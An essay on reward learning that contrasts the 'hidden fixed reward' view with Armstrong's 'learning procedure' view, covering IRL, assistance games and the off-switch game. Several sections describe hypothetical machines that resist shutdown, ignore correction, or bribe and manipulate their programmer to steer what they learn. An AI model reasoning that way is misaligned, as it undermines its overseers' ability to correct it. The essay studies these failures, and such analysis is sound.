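# Is reward a hidden fixed function or the output of a learning procedure?

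## How a machine infers a reward from behaviour

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what to pursue from what people do, choose or say, so no programmer has to write out the full objective. Engineers use it for robots that learn a task by watching someone do it. A similar approach has taught large language models to follow instructions and suit people's preferences (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, 2026).

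Researchers describe such a system in two ways. In the first, the person has a reward function before the machine does anything, and the machine gathers evidence about it. A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each outcome or course of events, with higher numbers meaning better. In the second, "the reward" is a name for the output of the machine's learning procedure, which takes in behaviour and produces probabilities over possible reward functions. The calculations may be identical, but the two descriptions lead a designer to look for mistakes in different places. This difference matters most once the machine can affect the behaviour it learns from.

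### Rewards, policies and histories

An agent, in this literature, is any program or robot that alternates between taking an action and receiving an observation until its run ends. The full sequence of actions and observations is its history. A policy is a rule that says which action to take after each history. The environment is whatever determines the observations that follow the agent's actions. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a probability distribution over the next observation, given the history so far and the latest action. The paper's reward function maps each complete history to one number. Other papers give reward at every step and add it up, which also yields one number per history, so the choice makes little difference.

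Stuart Armstrong's *Reward function learning: the value function* (2018) gives a small example. A household robot stands in the middle of a grid, with two uncooked pizzas to the north and a splash of mud to the south. One reward function gives 0.5 points for each pizza the robot cooks, the other gives 0.5 points for each splash it washes away, and both subtract 0.05 points for every turn the robot stays on. The best policy under the cooking reward is to go north, cook both pizzas and switch off, for a total of 0.95. The best policy under the washing reward is to go south, clean up the mud and switch off, for a total of 0.45. The environment is the same in both cases, so the difference in the best policy comes entirely from the reward function.

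In a grid that small, a programmer can write either reward in one line. Games are nearly as easy because they come with a score. Most tasks have no score, and the obvious substitute often fails. In a standard textbook example, a vacuum robot earns reward each time it cleans up dirt, so its best policy is to dump the dirt back on the floor and clean it up again, repeatedly. Armstrong and colleagues describe the usual pattern. The designer writes a simple proxy for what the user wants, the agent finds an unintended behaviour that scores well on the proxy, the designer adds a clause to rule it out, and the cycle repeats.

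Learning the reward from people is a way to end this cycle, or at least shorten it. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, go further and treat even a hand-written reward as evidence about the reward its author intended. They also count other behaviour as evidence. If somebody lunges for the off switch, the robot should infer that whatever it was about to do has a very low reward. Shoes in a neat row by the door are evidence too, because somebody took the trouble to arrange them.

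### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for a policy that earns as much reward as possible. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the IRL problem in 1998 as determining the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of its environment. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), by Andrew Ng and Russell, presented early algorithms and encountered a problem that remains. Any given behaviour is optimal under a large set of reward functions, including one that is zero everywhere, since every policy then does equally well. To choose among the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell used a heuristic that favours one separating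 the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives.

Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir gave up the search for a single answer. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), sketch a small world in which, from one state, the expert's chosen action leads to three different states with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A high reward at any one of the three would explain the choice, and the behaviour cannot say which. So the learner should keep all the candidates and give each a probability. Bayes' rule does the bookkeeping:

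$$P(R \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{P(\text{behaviour} \mid R)\; P(R)}{P(\text{behaviour})}$$

On the right, P(R) is the prior, the probability the learner gives a candidate reward before seeing any evidence. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a flat prior when the designer has no idea what to expect, one concentrated near zero when most states probably do not matter, and one with peaks at both ends for planning tasks, where a few states are goals and the rest are worth little. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability the learner gives that reward after seeing the evidence.

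The inference depends mostly on the remaining term, P(behaviour | R). This term expresses a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a person with reward function R would act. Without such a model, behaviour gives no information about rewards. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert is trying to maximise total reward and that the expert's policy stays the same over time. Other assumptions would fit into the same formula, and *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that each produces a different likelihood, but the formula gives no basis for choosing among them. Skalse and Abate (2024) write in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a complete account of how human preferences lead to human behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. Working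 algorithms use a much cruder model, usually the assumption that people do what is best for them, with some noise added.

An algorithm can rely on such assumptions even when nobody states them. Ng and Russell's rule of thumb, for example, amounts to a prior sharply concentrated around zero. Ramachandran and Amir proved that when the expert acts optimally and the learner knows the whole policy, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns exactly the most probable reward under that prior.

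The commonest version of "best, with noise" is the Boltzmann choice rule. Suppose that a person picks an option c from a set of options C. Then, in the form that Jeon and colleagues use,

$$P(c \mid R, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, R(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, R(c'))}$$

Beta measures how reliably the person picks what the reward function favours. At zero, the person chooses at random. As beta grows, the probability of choosing the best option approaches one, and in the limit each choice implies that the chosen option is at least as good as every option passed over. Jeon and colleagues also give a reason for the exponential form. If we assume only that a person settles, on average, for an option within some margin of the best, the exponential distribution over their choices adds the fewest further assumptions. A wider margin corresponds to a lower beta.

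More broadly, they argue that one rule can cover very different kinds of feedback, provided the designer specifies the person's options. When someone compares two robot motions, the options are those two motions. When someone demonstrates a task, the options are all the motions they could have shown. With the off switch, the options are letting the robot carry on and having it stop where it is.

### Tea or coffee

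For example, a machine might observe a person choosing between tea and coffee and compare two candidate rewards. The tea reward gives 1 to tea and 0 to coffee, and the coffee reward gives the reverse. The machine initially assigns each reward a probability of 0.5 and uses the Boltzmann rule with beta = 1.

The person takes tea. If the tea reward is right, the rule gives that choice a probability of e/(e + 1), where e is about 2.72, which comes to 0.73. If the coffee reward is right, tea is the worse option and its probability is 1/(e + 1), or 0.27. Bayes' rule then gives the tea reward

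$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.73}{0.5 \times 0.73 + 0.5 \times 0.27} = 0.73$$

The next day the person takes tea again. The machine now starts from 0.73 instead of 0.5, and the same calculation gives 0.88. Each cup of tea multiplies the odds on the tea reward by e, and each cup of coffee divides them by e, so one cup of each would have left the machine at 0.5.

To act, the machine must turn these probabilities over rewards into a decision. Ramachandran and Amir proved that a learner minimises its average loss over the posterior by following the policy that is best for the average reward function. Here the average reward function gives tea 0.88 × 1 + 0.12 × 0 = 0.88 and coffee 0.12, so the machine makes tea.

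The figure of 0.88 depends on beta and on the options the machine assumes the person had. With beta at 0.1, the same two cups of tea give 0.55, and with beta at 5 they give more than 0.9999. If the coffee jar was empty on both days, the person had only one option, so both candidate rewards give tea a probability of 1 and the answer stays at 0.5. A machine that did not know about the jar would still calculate 0.88. Jeon and colleagues warn that when nobody shows the person an explicit list of options, the designer has to guess what the options were and may guess wrong.

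### A fact in the person, or only a rule?

In the example, 0.88 is both the probability that the tea reward is the right one and the value that the machine assigns to serving tea. The two are equal because the rewards are 0 and 1. The dispute is over whether 0.88 is a belief about some fact in the person, which could turn out to be mistaken, or whether the rule that produced it (this prior, this beta, these two options) is all there is to analyse.

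Papers on IRL usually assume that reward is a hidden fixed function. *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the demonstrator as optimising "a fixed but unknown ground truth reward function", and Abdel Sadek and colleagues judge a learner by how far its estimates fall from such a function. This is sound in a simulation, where the experimenters supply the true reward. Ramachandran and Amir, for example, tested their method on random worlds of 10 to 1,000 states. They drew the rewards themselves, had artificial agents act on them, and measured how close the inferred rewards came to the real ones. Nobody can look up the tea drinker's true reward in this way, and success in simulation is no evidence that people have a fixed reward function.

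The existence question is whether a person has a true reward for the machine to find. Armstrong's essay *Learning values, or defining them?* (2017) compares two questions: whether there is a teapot between the orbits of Earth and Mars, and who won the 1986 World Cup match between England and Argentina, in which Diego Maradona scored with his hand and the referee let the goal stand. Perhaps nobody will ever settle either one, but the first has an answer that a probe in the right place could have found. We already know everything relevant about the match, so the second depends only on whether "won" means the official result or a victory within the rules. Armstrong holds that anyone who speaks of a person's true reward has to show that it is like the teapot, and that most papers on learning human values have not done so, but offer a procedure and call it an estimate. For a preference between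 tea and coffee, the teapot seems the better comparison, since the person could probably just say which they like.

Many people have no ready answer to a question such as how much comfort now is worth a year of good health at eighty, and for such questions the football match looks like the closer comparison.

Whether or not a hidden reward function exists, a separate modelling question is whether describing reward as a hidden fixed function or as the output of a learning procedure exposes more of the faults in a reward-learning system. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, developed this question in exchanges between 2016 and 2020. Stuart Armstrong's *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016) criticised both IRL and the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues had proposed in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*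 (2016). In an assistance game, a human and a robot share a reward function that the robot does not at first know. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, defended the usual approach in the comments, and Armstrong formalised his own position, first in *Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning* (2017) and then in the 2020 paper on pitfalls.

In *Learning values, or defining them?*, Armstrong argues from how designers behave. A designer who believes in a true reward will respond to a flaw in the learning procedure by trying to make it converge better on that reward, although nobody has satisfactorily defined what it should converge on. A designer who looks only at the procedure will ask whether it is a good definition of what people value. In the tea example, the first designer collects data on more cups or adjusts beta, while the second asks whether choices at a drinks table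 should decide the matter. Armstrong thinks his argument holds even if a true reward exists.

Christiano described values as "latent structure that is fixed at the beginning of the AI's life". He modelled them this way for a practical reason, which is that if the machine's actions cannot change the reward, the machine has nothing to gain by pushing the person towards a convenient answer. A designer could choose this model for its effect on the machine's behaviour, even while doubting that anybody's mind contains a fixed value for tea.

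How much it matters whether a hidden reward exists depends on what the inferred reward is used for. Skalse and Abate observe that when engineers use IRL only to copy a skill, the inferred preferences need not match the demonstrator's real intentions, as long as they help the machine copy the skill. For example, a machine can learn to make tea as its owner does even if the inferred reward doesn't describe what the owner wants. But if the machine has to decide what its owner would want in a situation the owner has never faced, the inferred reward needs to be right about the owner, and a designer then has to say what would make it right.

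## The case for a hidden fixed reward

On the hidden-reward view, a machine's judgement of what its owner would want is right if it agrees with the owner's reward function. That function exists before the machine acts, and it helps cause what the owner says and does. Most of the case for the view comes from this causal order.

### A belief the machine cannot steer

Before the first cup in the tea example, the machine can work out that tea would raise its belief in the tea reward from 0.5 to 0.73 and that coffee would lower it to 0.27. The two choices are equally likely at this point, so the average of the machine's possible future beliefs is

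$$0.5 \times 0.73 + 0.5 \times 0.27 = 0.5$$

which is the belief it already holds.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), named this rule in his essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). The average of one's possible future beliefs, weighted by how likely each is, must equal one's present belief. The possible changes can differ in size. On the second day, the machine's belief starts at 0.73, and it gives tea a probability of about 0.61. Another cup of tea would raise its belief by 0.15 and a cup of coffee would lower it by 0.23, but coffee is less likely, so the average is still 0.73. Yudkowsky illustrates how people break the rule with the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631. The court took a wicked life as proof that the accused was a witch, and also a virtuous one, because witches pretend to be good, so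 any evidence could make it more confident.

A machine that learns from people also chooses what to look at, and it might choose with a result in mind. Write a for the machine's action and o for what the person then does. The machine's expected belief in a reward R after taking the action is

$$\sum_o P(o \mid a)\, P(R \mid o, a) = P(R \mid a) = P(R)$$

The first equality is ordinary probability theory. The second holds only if the action cannot change the reward, which the hidden-reward view assumes. Since the result is the same for every action, it is the same for every policy.

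Suppose that tea is less trouble to make, so the machine would do better if the tea reward were the right one. If it hid the coffee jar, the person would certainly take tea. With nothing else to drink, though, that choice would be no evidence of taste, so the machine's belief in the tea reward would stay at 0.5. It could instead ask so clearly that the person answers with beta at 5 rather than 1. Its belief would then go to 0.993 or 0.007, depending on the answer, but the average would still be 0.5. The machine can affect how much it learns, but it can't expect to shift its belief toward tea. Under a cruder rule, which assumes that people like whatever they drink, hiding the jar would take the machine from 0.5 to certainty. Christiano's defence of fixed values relied on this difference, though Armstrong doubted that practical systems would satisfy the assumption behind it.

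The machine calculates these averages from its own model, so they are only as accurate as that model. If the jar is empty and its model doesn't reflect this, anyone who knows the jar is empty can predict that the machine's belief in the tea reward will rise with every cup.

### What counts as a mistake

Most people would call the machine's 0.88 after two cups of tea in that kitchen a mistake. The hidden-reward view easily explains why: the cups carried no information about the person's taste. Someone who treats the learning procedure as basic can also object to the 0.88, but needs other grounds, perhaps a second procedure that takes the jar into account.

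Much of the field's vocabulary assumes that there is a true reward to get wrong. A behavioural model is misspecified if it differs from the way the person's reward produces their behaviour. A learner converges if its posterior concentrates on the true reward. Regret is the difference between what a learner could have earned and what it did earn, both measured by the true reward.

A recent definition shows how directly regret depends on the hidden quantity. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a human and an assistant who interact for T rounds. In each round the human has a preference, θ, that the assistant cannot see. The human acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive the same reward, a number between 0 and 1. Their "assistance regret" is

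$$\alpha \max_{\pi_H,\, \pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H^{(t)}, \pi_A^{(t)}; \theta_t)$$

The second sum is what the pair actually earned, and the first is what the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight, would have earned on the same preferences. Neither sum could be calculated without θ. The factor α is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, because the paper proves that no efficient algorithm can keep regret low against a larger share of the best result unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false. With this α, regret under the paper's algorithms grows no faster than roughly T to the power of 3/4, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

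The guarantee covers every possible sequence of preferences, so a designer can rely on it without knowing the true sequence. This matters because nobody can calculate either sum for a real person, whose θ can't be observed. The guarantee does require that the preferences not react to the assistant. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let preferences differ from round to round but fix them all before play begins, and they prove basic limits on what an assistant can learn when preferences may respond to earlier rounds.

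### The assistance game

In an assistance game, the hidden reward gives the machine a reason to cooperate with the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed the game because they saw two faults in plain IRL. First, a robot that adopts the reward it infers from watching somebody make coffee will try to get coffee for itself, when it should help the person get some. Second, IRL assumes that people act as efficiently as they would if no robot were there, which is a poor way to teach. A good teacher explains the steps, points out where the spare coffee is and lets the learner try.

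The formal game has a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, a rule for how the state changes, and a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) that depends on the state, both actions and a parameter θ. At the start, chance picks θ from a prior that both players know, and θ never changes after that. Only the human sees θ. At every step, both players observe the state, choose actions, see each other's choice and receive the same reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's posterior over θ. The robot can therefore summarize everything useful it has learned from the past as a belief about one fixed quantity.

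In one example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 50 of each kind or 90 of one kind. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.51 and the robot starts with a flat prior over θ. A person acting alone would make two paperclips. The robot would then learn only that θ is above 0.5, estimate it at 0.75, and make 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, which is worth 0.02 less than two paperclips, the robot concludes that the two kinds are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. So the person has a reason to teach the robot, even though teaching isn't part of the objective.

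### When it pays to let the person decide

The same uncertainty can give a robot a reason to accept being switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to a single decision about an action whose value only the human knows. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

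Say that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. Switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, the human allows the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The gain from waiting shrinks as the robot becomes surer that the action is good:

| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Switch off | Let the human decide | Gain from waiting |
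|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 0 | 9.9 | 0.1 |

The paper proves more generally that if the human chooses rationally, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. This is a version of a familiar theorem in decision theory that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. But waiting helps only if the human's choice gives the robot information about whether the action is good. If lightning threw the switch half the time, waiting would be worth only 1 in the first row of the table, and the robot would do better to disable the switch and get 2.

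A person's decision to switch the robot off is less reliable than a perfect judge's but more informative than a lightning strike. Let p be the probability that the action is good, with p at least a half, and let q be the probability that the human judges it correctly. Waiting is then worth 10(p + q − 1) and acting is worth 10(2p − 1), so the robot should defer only if q is greater than p, meaning that the human is more reliable than its own best guess. The off-switch paper uses a more realistic model, in which people err less when more is at stake. It gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Putting an off switch within the toddler's reach would be a bad idea, because the car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving.

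A designer might try to keep the robot deferential by making it permanently unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulated version of the game. Extra uncertainty strengthened the incentive to wait, but the robot was most useful to the human when its uncertainty matched that of a correct Bayesian calculation. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) reports a related result for robots that learn a person's utility from stated preferences. Such a robot always stays under supervision if the person is rational. When the person's rationality is limited, it can do so only if it represents its own uncertainty about what the person wants. A model that returns a single best guess does not represent that uncertainty.

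Asking also takes up people's time. If a question lowers the human's payoff by 0.2, it is well worth asking at a probability of 0.6, where the answer adds 4, but not at 0.99, where it adds 0.1. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents a language-model assistant built around this comparison. The assistant keeps a weighted list of guesses about what the user intends, simulates the possible answers to a question, and asks only if the expected improvement exceeds the loss from asking. On a benchmark of household tasks, it satisfied between 56 and 59 per cent of users' preferences. A model the researchers had trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. The assistant also did about six points better than one that always asked. When users could easily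 correct it afterwards, it often chose to act first and wait for corrections.

### Fully updated deference

A household assistant can harmlessly stop asking about dinner once it knows what the household eats, but MIRI researchers see the same tendency as a serious flaw in a very capable machine. They call this the problem of fully updated deference. The machine defers because the human knows something that it doesn't, so it loses that reason once it has learned all it can about the human's values. A machine that can foresee this has a reason to resist being switched off now, so that it can finish learning and then act on what it has learned.

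The calculation above shows how this could happen. With p at 0.6 and a human who judges correctly 95 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 5.5. If the machine could disable the switch, study the human until it knew for certain whether the action was good, and then decide, its expected payoff would be 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that the off switch is the only source of information in their game, and that a machine with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then choose.

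Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the danger with a machine whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. People try to switch it off, and point out that it doesn't yet know the colour. The machine asks them, and once they answer, it no longer needs them. The article also includes an exchange about the problem between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper.

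Russell replied that such a machine must have started with a prior that gave zero probability to what people really want. With a broad prior, it would converge gradually, and would act cautiously and ask permission while it was unsure. If the prior left out the true reward but included a very close one, under which people got 99.9 per cent of what they could have had, they would probably still be far better off than without the machine. Russell also denied that the machine could simply refuse to be switched off and go on watching. Watching is also an action, and might use scarce resources or block a railway line, so the machine should ask permission to watch unless watching were certain to be harmless.

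Yudkowsky answered that a learner stops looking for evidence when more evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain, and that it can foresee this moment. In Yudkowsky's view, any rule for learning values that anyone now knows how to write would by then have settled on something far from what people value. Nobody would need to switch off a machine with a perfect rule, but a machine with a flawed rule would not let anybody correct the flaw.

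Astral Codex Ten suggests that the two disagree mainly about whether the machine's model of human values can be wrong beyond correction, and the numbers support this. If a machine is 99 per cent sure and its confidence is justified, the human loses only 0.1 on average when the machine acts without asking. Its failure to defer is dangerous when that confidence is badly mistaken.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a small error can have that effect. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one. The risky action is worth 2 if a hidden parameter is 0 and −50 if it is 1, and both values are equally likely. In nine cases out of ten, the programmers have written the reward function correctly. In the tenth, a sign error makes the risky action appear to be worth 54 instead of −50 when the parameter is 1, so the robot takes it whatever the human says.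 If the human tells the robot that the parameter is 1 and the robot believes it, its estimate of the risky action only rises, from 28 to 54. In 5 per cent of all cases, the robot has the error and the parameter is 1, so it loses 50. No policy for the human can make up for that loss, since no other case earns more than 2.

In Carey's game, an off switch makes no difference if the robot is free to ignore it. If the programmers hard-wire the robot to obey the switch, the human can bring the average up to 0.9, but the problem returns if the robot finds a way to avoid situations where the switch works. *Human Control* (2023) formally states the conditions that must hold for a robot in an assistance game to shut down when it should, including that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the robot knows what the human has observed.

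Russell's broad prior would deal with Carey's sign error if it included the correct sign. Carey argues that nobody can calculate with a prior over every possible world and every possible set of values, so engineers will have to use approximations, each of which may leave something out. This seems right, so uncertainty about a hidden reward is no substitute for an off switch that works even when the machine's model is wrong. The argument is a weaker objection to the hidden-reward view as a way of analysing machines, because Carey's demonstration depends on distinguishing the human's true reward function from the one in the robot's code.

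### Assistance games in 2026

Researchers continue to build on the same foundation. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) ask how a person can correct a robot's belief with a single move. A human and a robot are building one of two shapes out of blocks, and only the human knows which shape is the goal. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player will add one more. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

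Suppose that the robot uses ordinary IRL and assumes that the human acts as if alone. A human who wants the wide shape must put a block at the side. A human who wants the tall one can start with either position, and so chooses the side half the time. If the robot's prior for the wide shape is b, then after seeing a block at the side its posterior is

$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - b)} = \frac{2b}{1 + b}$$

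When b is 0.25, this comes to 0.4, so the robot still favours the tall shape and puts its own block on top. If the human puts a block on top instead, the robot is sure that the goal is the tall shape and completes it with a block at the side. Whenever b is below one third, a human who wants the wide shape cannot get it, no matter how rationally the human acts or how rational the robot assumes the human to be.

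The robot can solve this problem by assuming that the human anticipates how a robot will react. A first block on top shows an ordinary IRL robot that the human wants the tall shape, but a block at the side leaves it uncertain. Somebody who wants the tall shape should therefore start on top, and only somebody who wants the wide shape should start at the side. A robot that follows this reasoning infers the wide shape from a block at the side. Whatever its prior, the probability it assigns to the wide shape approaches 1 as the human's choices become more reliable. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies for the whole game, as long as each goal has its own moves to signal it and signalling carries no penalty. The calculation takes about as long as planning with a known goal.

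The paper uses "corrigible" to mean that the human can bring about any goal on the robot's list, whatever the robot believed at first. A third shape missing from the list would raise Carey's problem again. The method also relies on the human to consider how the robot will interpret their actions. Someone who wants the tall shape but doesn't consider the robot will start at the side half the time, and the robot will then confidently build the wide one. The paper answers critics of such robots by arguing that the robots at least respond more to what people do.

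Here, as in the 2026 papers by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, the person knows the goal and the machine does not. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues test their assistant on a second language model that plays the user and receives the true intent in advance. This assumption is reasonable for someone who wants a particular shape or dinner. It fits less well when people face two options that they cannot compare, such as comfort now and a year of good health at eighty. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if such people have to choose anyway, they may choose differently on different days, and the robot will model them as less than rational. Under the off-switch calculation, the robot then has less reason to defer to them.

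## The case for starting from the learning procedure

Stuart Armstrong instead starts from the rule that a designer writes to turn observations into a judgement about reward, and asks what a machine following that rule would do. The rule returns an answer even when people choose differently from one day to the next, so this approach can leave open whether a fixed reward lies behind their choices.

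### A table of histories

Armstrong set out the definition in 2017 for a machine that has a finite set of candidate reward functions and acts for a fixed number of turns. The machine might play an assistance game, ask questions or simply watch people, but it always ends with a probability for each candidate. A designer could therefore describe the algorithm as a table that lists the final probabilities for each complete history. Armstrong calls this a universal definition of reward learning and treats the table as equivalent to the algorithm. Under this definition, two programs that produce the same table are the same learner, even if only one programmer talks about a person's true reward.

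In the 2020 paper on pitfalls, Armstrong and colleagues use the Greek letter rho for this map. A learning procedure ρ gives every complete history h a distribution over reward functions R:

$$P(R \mid h, \rho)$$

The paper justifies such a broad definition on the grounds that anything we would informally call reward learning must at least be able to produce these probabilities.

The machine in the tea example fits the definition of a learning procedure. After a history containing two cups of tea, its rule returns 0.88 for the tea reward and 0.12 for the coffee reward. The cruder rule that people like whatever they drink is also a learning procedure, and for the same history it returns 1 for the tea reward and 0 for the coffee reward.

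Armstrong's version does not require a prior. Bayesian inference starts from a prior and updates it on evidence, while Armstrong starts from the probabilities that the map returns at the end of the run. Any probability the machine assigns to the tea reward halfway through is its current estimate of what the map will return at the end, and some algorithms make no such estimate.

Armstrong did not claim the mathematics was new. When a reader asked how the formalism differed from that of an earlier paper, Armstrong replied that it added nothing and was there for later posts to use. The new step was to define learning as the map, without reference to anything the machine learns about.

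This makes the definition very permissive. Armstrong's *Learning and manipulating learning* (2020) points out that it covers a machine that writes its own goal on the ground and then reads it. Armstrong considered reserving the word "learning" for better-behaved procedures, but decided against it because people already use it for procedures, such as asking the programmer, that can go wrong in the same way.

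### The value of a policy

A machine that is still learning its reward also needs some way to compare policies. Armstrong and colleagues score each policy π by the reward function that the machine will finally have learnt:

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi) \sum_{R} P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R(h)$$

The outer sum runs over complete histories, weighted by how likely the machine thinks each one is under the policy. The inner sum takes a single history, scores it under every candidate reward, and averages the scores using the probabilities that ρ gives for that same history. The inner sum depends only on h, so it is itself a reward function:

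$$R^{\rho}(h) = \sum_{R} P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R(h)$$

Substituting it into the first formula gives

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi)\, R^{\rho}(h)$$

which is just the expected value of R-rho. So a machine that learns its reward while pursuing it acts exactly like a machine that has had one fixed reward function, R-rho, from the start. In the tea example, the 0.88 that the machine assigned to serving tea after two cups was the R-rho of that history.

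In R-rho, the history determines both what the machine has achieved and which reward function measures that achievement. A machine can therefore raise its score either by achieving more or by bringing about a history that changes the reward function.

### Cake or death

Armstrong's *Cake, or death!* (2012) illustrates this with a small calculation. An agent does not know whether its programmer wants cake or death, so it assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two reward functions, one that gives a point for each cake and one that gives a point for each death. It can make one cake or cause three deaths. Before doing either, it can ask the programmer without losing any reward, and it takes the answer as final.

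| What happens | Reward finally learnt | R-rho |
|---|---|---|
| No question, one cake | Half cake, half death | 0.5 |
| No question, three deaths | Half cake, half death | 1.5 |
| The programmer says "cake", one cake | Cake | 1 |
| The programmer says "death", three deaths | Death | 3 |

If the agent thinks the programmer is equally likely to say "cake" or "death", asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. This is more than the 1.5 it can get without asking, so it asks. But if it works out that the programmer would say "cake", asking is worth only 1, so it doesn't ask and causes three deaths. In *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* (2020), Armstrong adds that the agent will try to trick, force or bribe the programmer into saying "death". If it succeeds, it gets 3 instead of the 1 it would get from the honest answer.

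One possible fix is to have the agent judge the future by its present mixture of rewards. Three deaths are then worth 1.5 whatever the programmer says, so the agent gains nothing from a bribe. But a cake is worth only 0.5, so asking is worth 1, the average of 0.5 and 1.5. The agent does better to cause the three deaths without asking, which is worth 1.5. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes the general problem as a conflict between learning future values and following current ones, which gives an agent a motive to manipulate the process that selects its values.

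The procedure in this example sounds Bayesian because it has a 50-50 prior on cake and death and updates on what the programmer says. Yet an agent that plans to bribe the programmer knows in advance that its belief in the death reward will go from 0.5 to 1, which breaks conservation of expected evidence. The procedure lacks a model of how the programmer arrives at an answer. With such a model, the agent would learn nothing from a bribed answer, just as the tea machine learnt nothing by hiding the coffee jar. Someone who holds the hidden-reward view can therefore blame a bad update rule. Armstrong would agree that the rule is bad, but the example shows that "a prior and an update" describes the bad rule as well as a good one, so a designer has to check what the map does.

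The manipulation need not involve force. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker, for a reward of 10, or a doctor, for a reward of 1, and treats the answer as final. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can determine the answer by choosing which parent to ask.

A more careful learning procedure is not always safer. *Learning and manipulating learning* uses the old riddle of two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. A machine wants to know whether people prefer cake or death. It could immediately ask a random guard and accept the answer, or it could first work out which guard is truthful and ask that one only once it is sure. The second plan is more careful, but it lets the machine influence what it learns. Suppose the machine is almost certain that the red guard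 is truthful, expects this guard to say "cake", and would find death easier to provide. It can stop investigating just short of certainty, so that it never asks. If it is powerful enough, it can also take control of the guard before asking and force the answer "death". It could do neither if it had to ask a random guard immediately.

### Why the combined reward is not enough

Even if the agent's behaviour is the same as maximising R-rho, a designer who examines only R-rho can miss a problem with the learning procedure, because a reward of this form can be acceptable. *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* gives the example of a medical machine that knows an operation would help a patient but may not operate without the patient's consent. Its reward for operating depends on what the patient says, so it will try to persuade the patient to agree. The cake-or-death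 agent's reward also depends on what a person says, and it also tries to influence the answer. We want a doctor to argue for a useful operation, within limits, but we do not want a machine to persuade its programmer to answer "death".

Any R-rho can come from a procedure that is impossible to manipulate. For example, a second agent could have a procedure that returns the cake-or-death agent's R-rho with certainty after every history. This agent has nothing to learn, so its actions cannot change the result of its learning. It would still bribe the programmer, because its fixed reward function gives 3 points for three deaths after the word "death". The two agents behave identically, but only the first has a fault in its learning, while the second simply has a terrible goal. Armstrong and colleagues note that one cannot tell from R-rho whether a procedure is open to this kind of manipulation,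 so they study the procedure itself.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, accepted much of this in a reply to the 2020 essay but drew a narrower conclusion. Shah claimed that an agent with an optimal policy for an assistance game will not rig its learning relative to that game's prior. If the prior and the update rule lead to bad behaviour, the designer has a different kind of problem. This distinction seems fair, and the second agent illustrates it. But the designer still has to examine the map to find out which kind of problem a given system has.

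### Finding values or defining them

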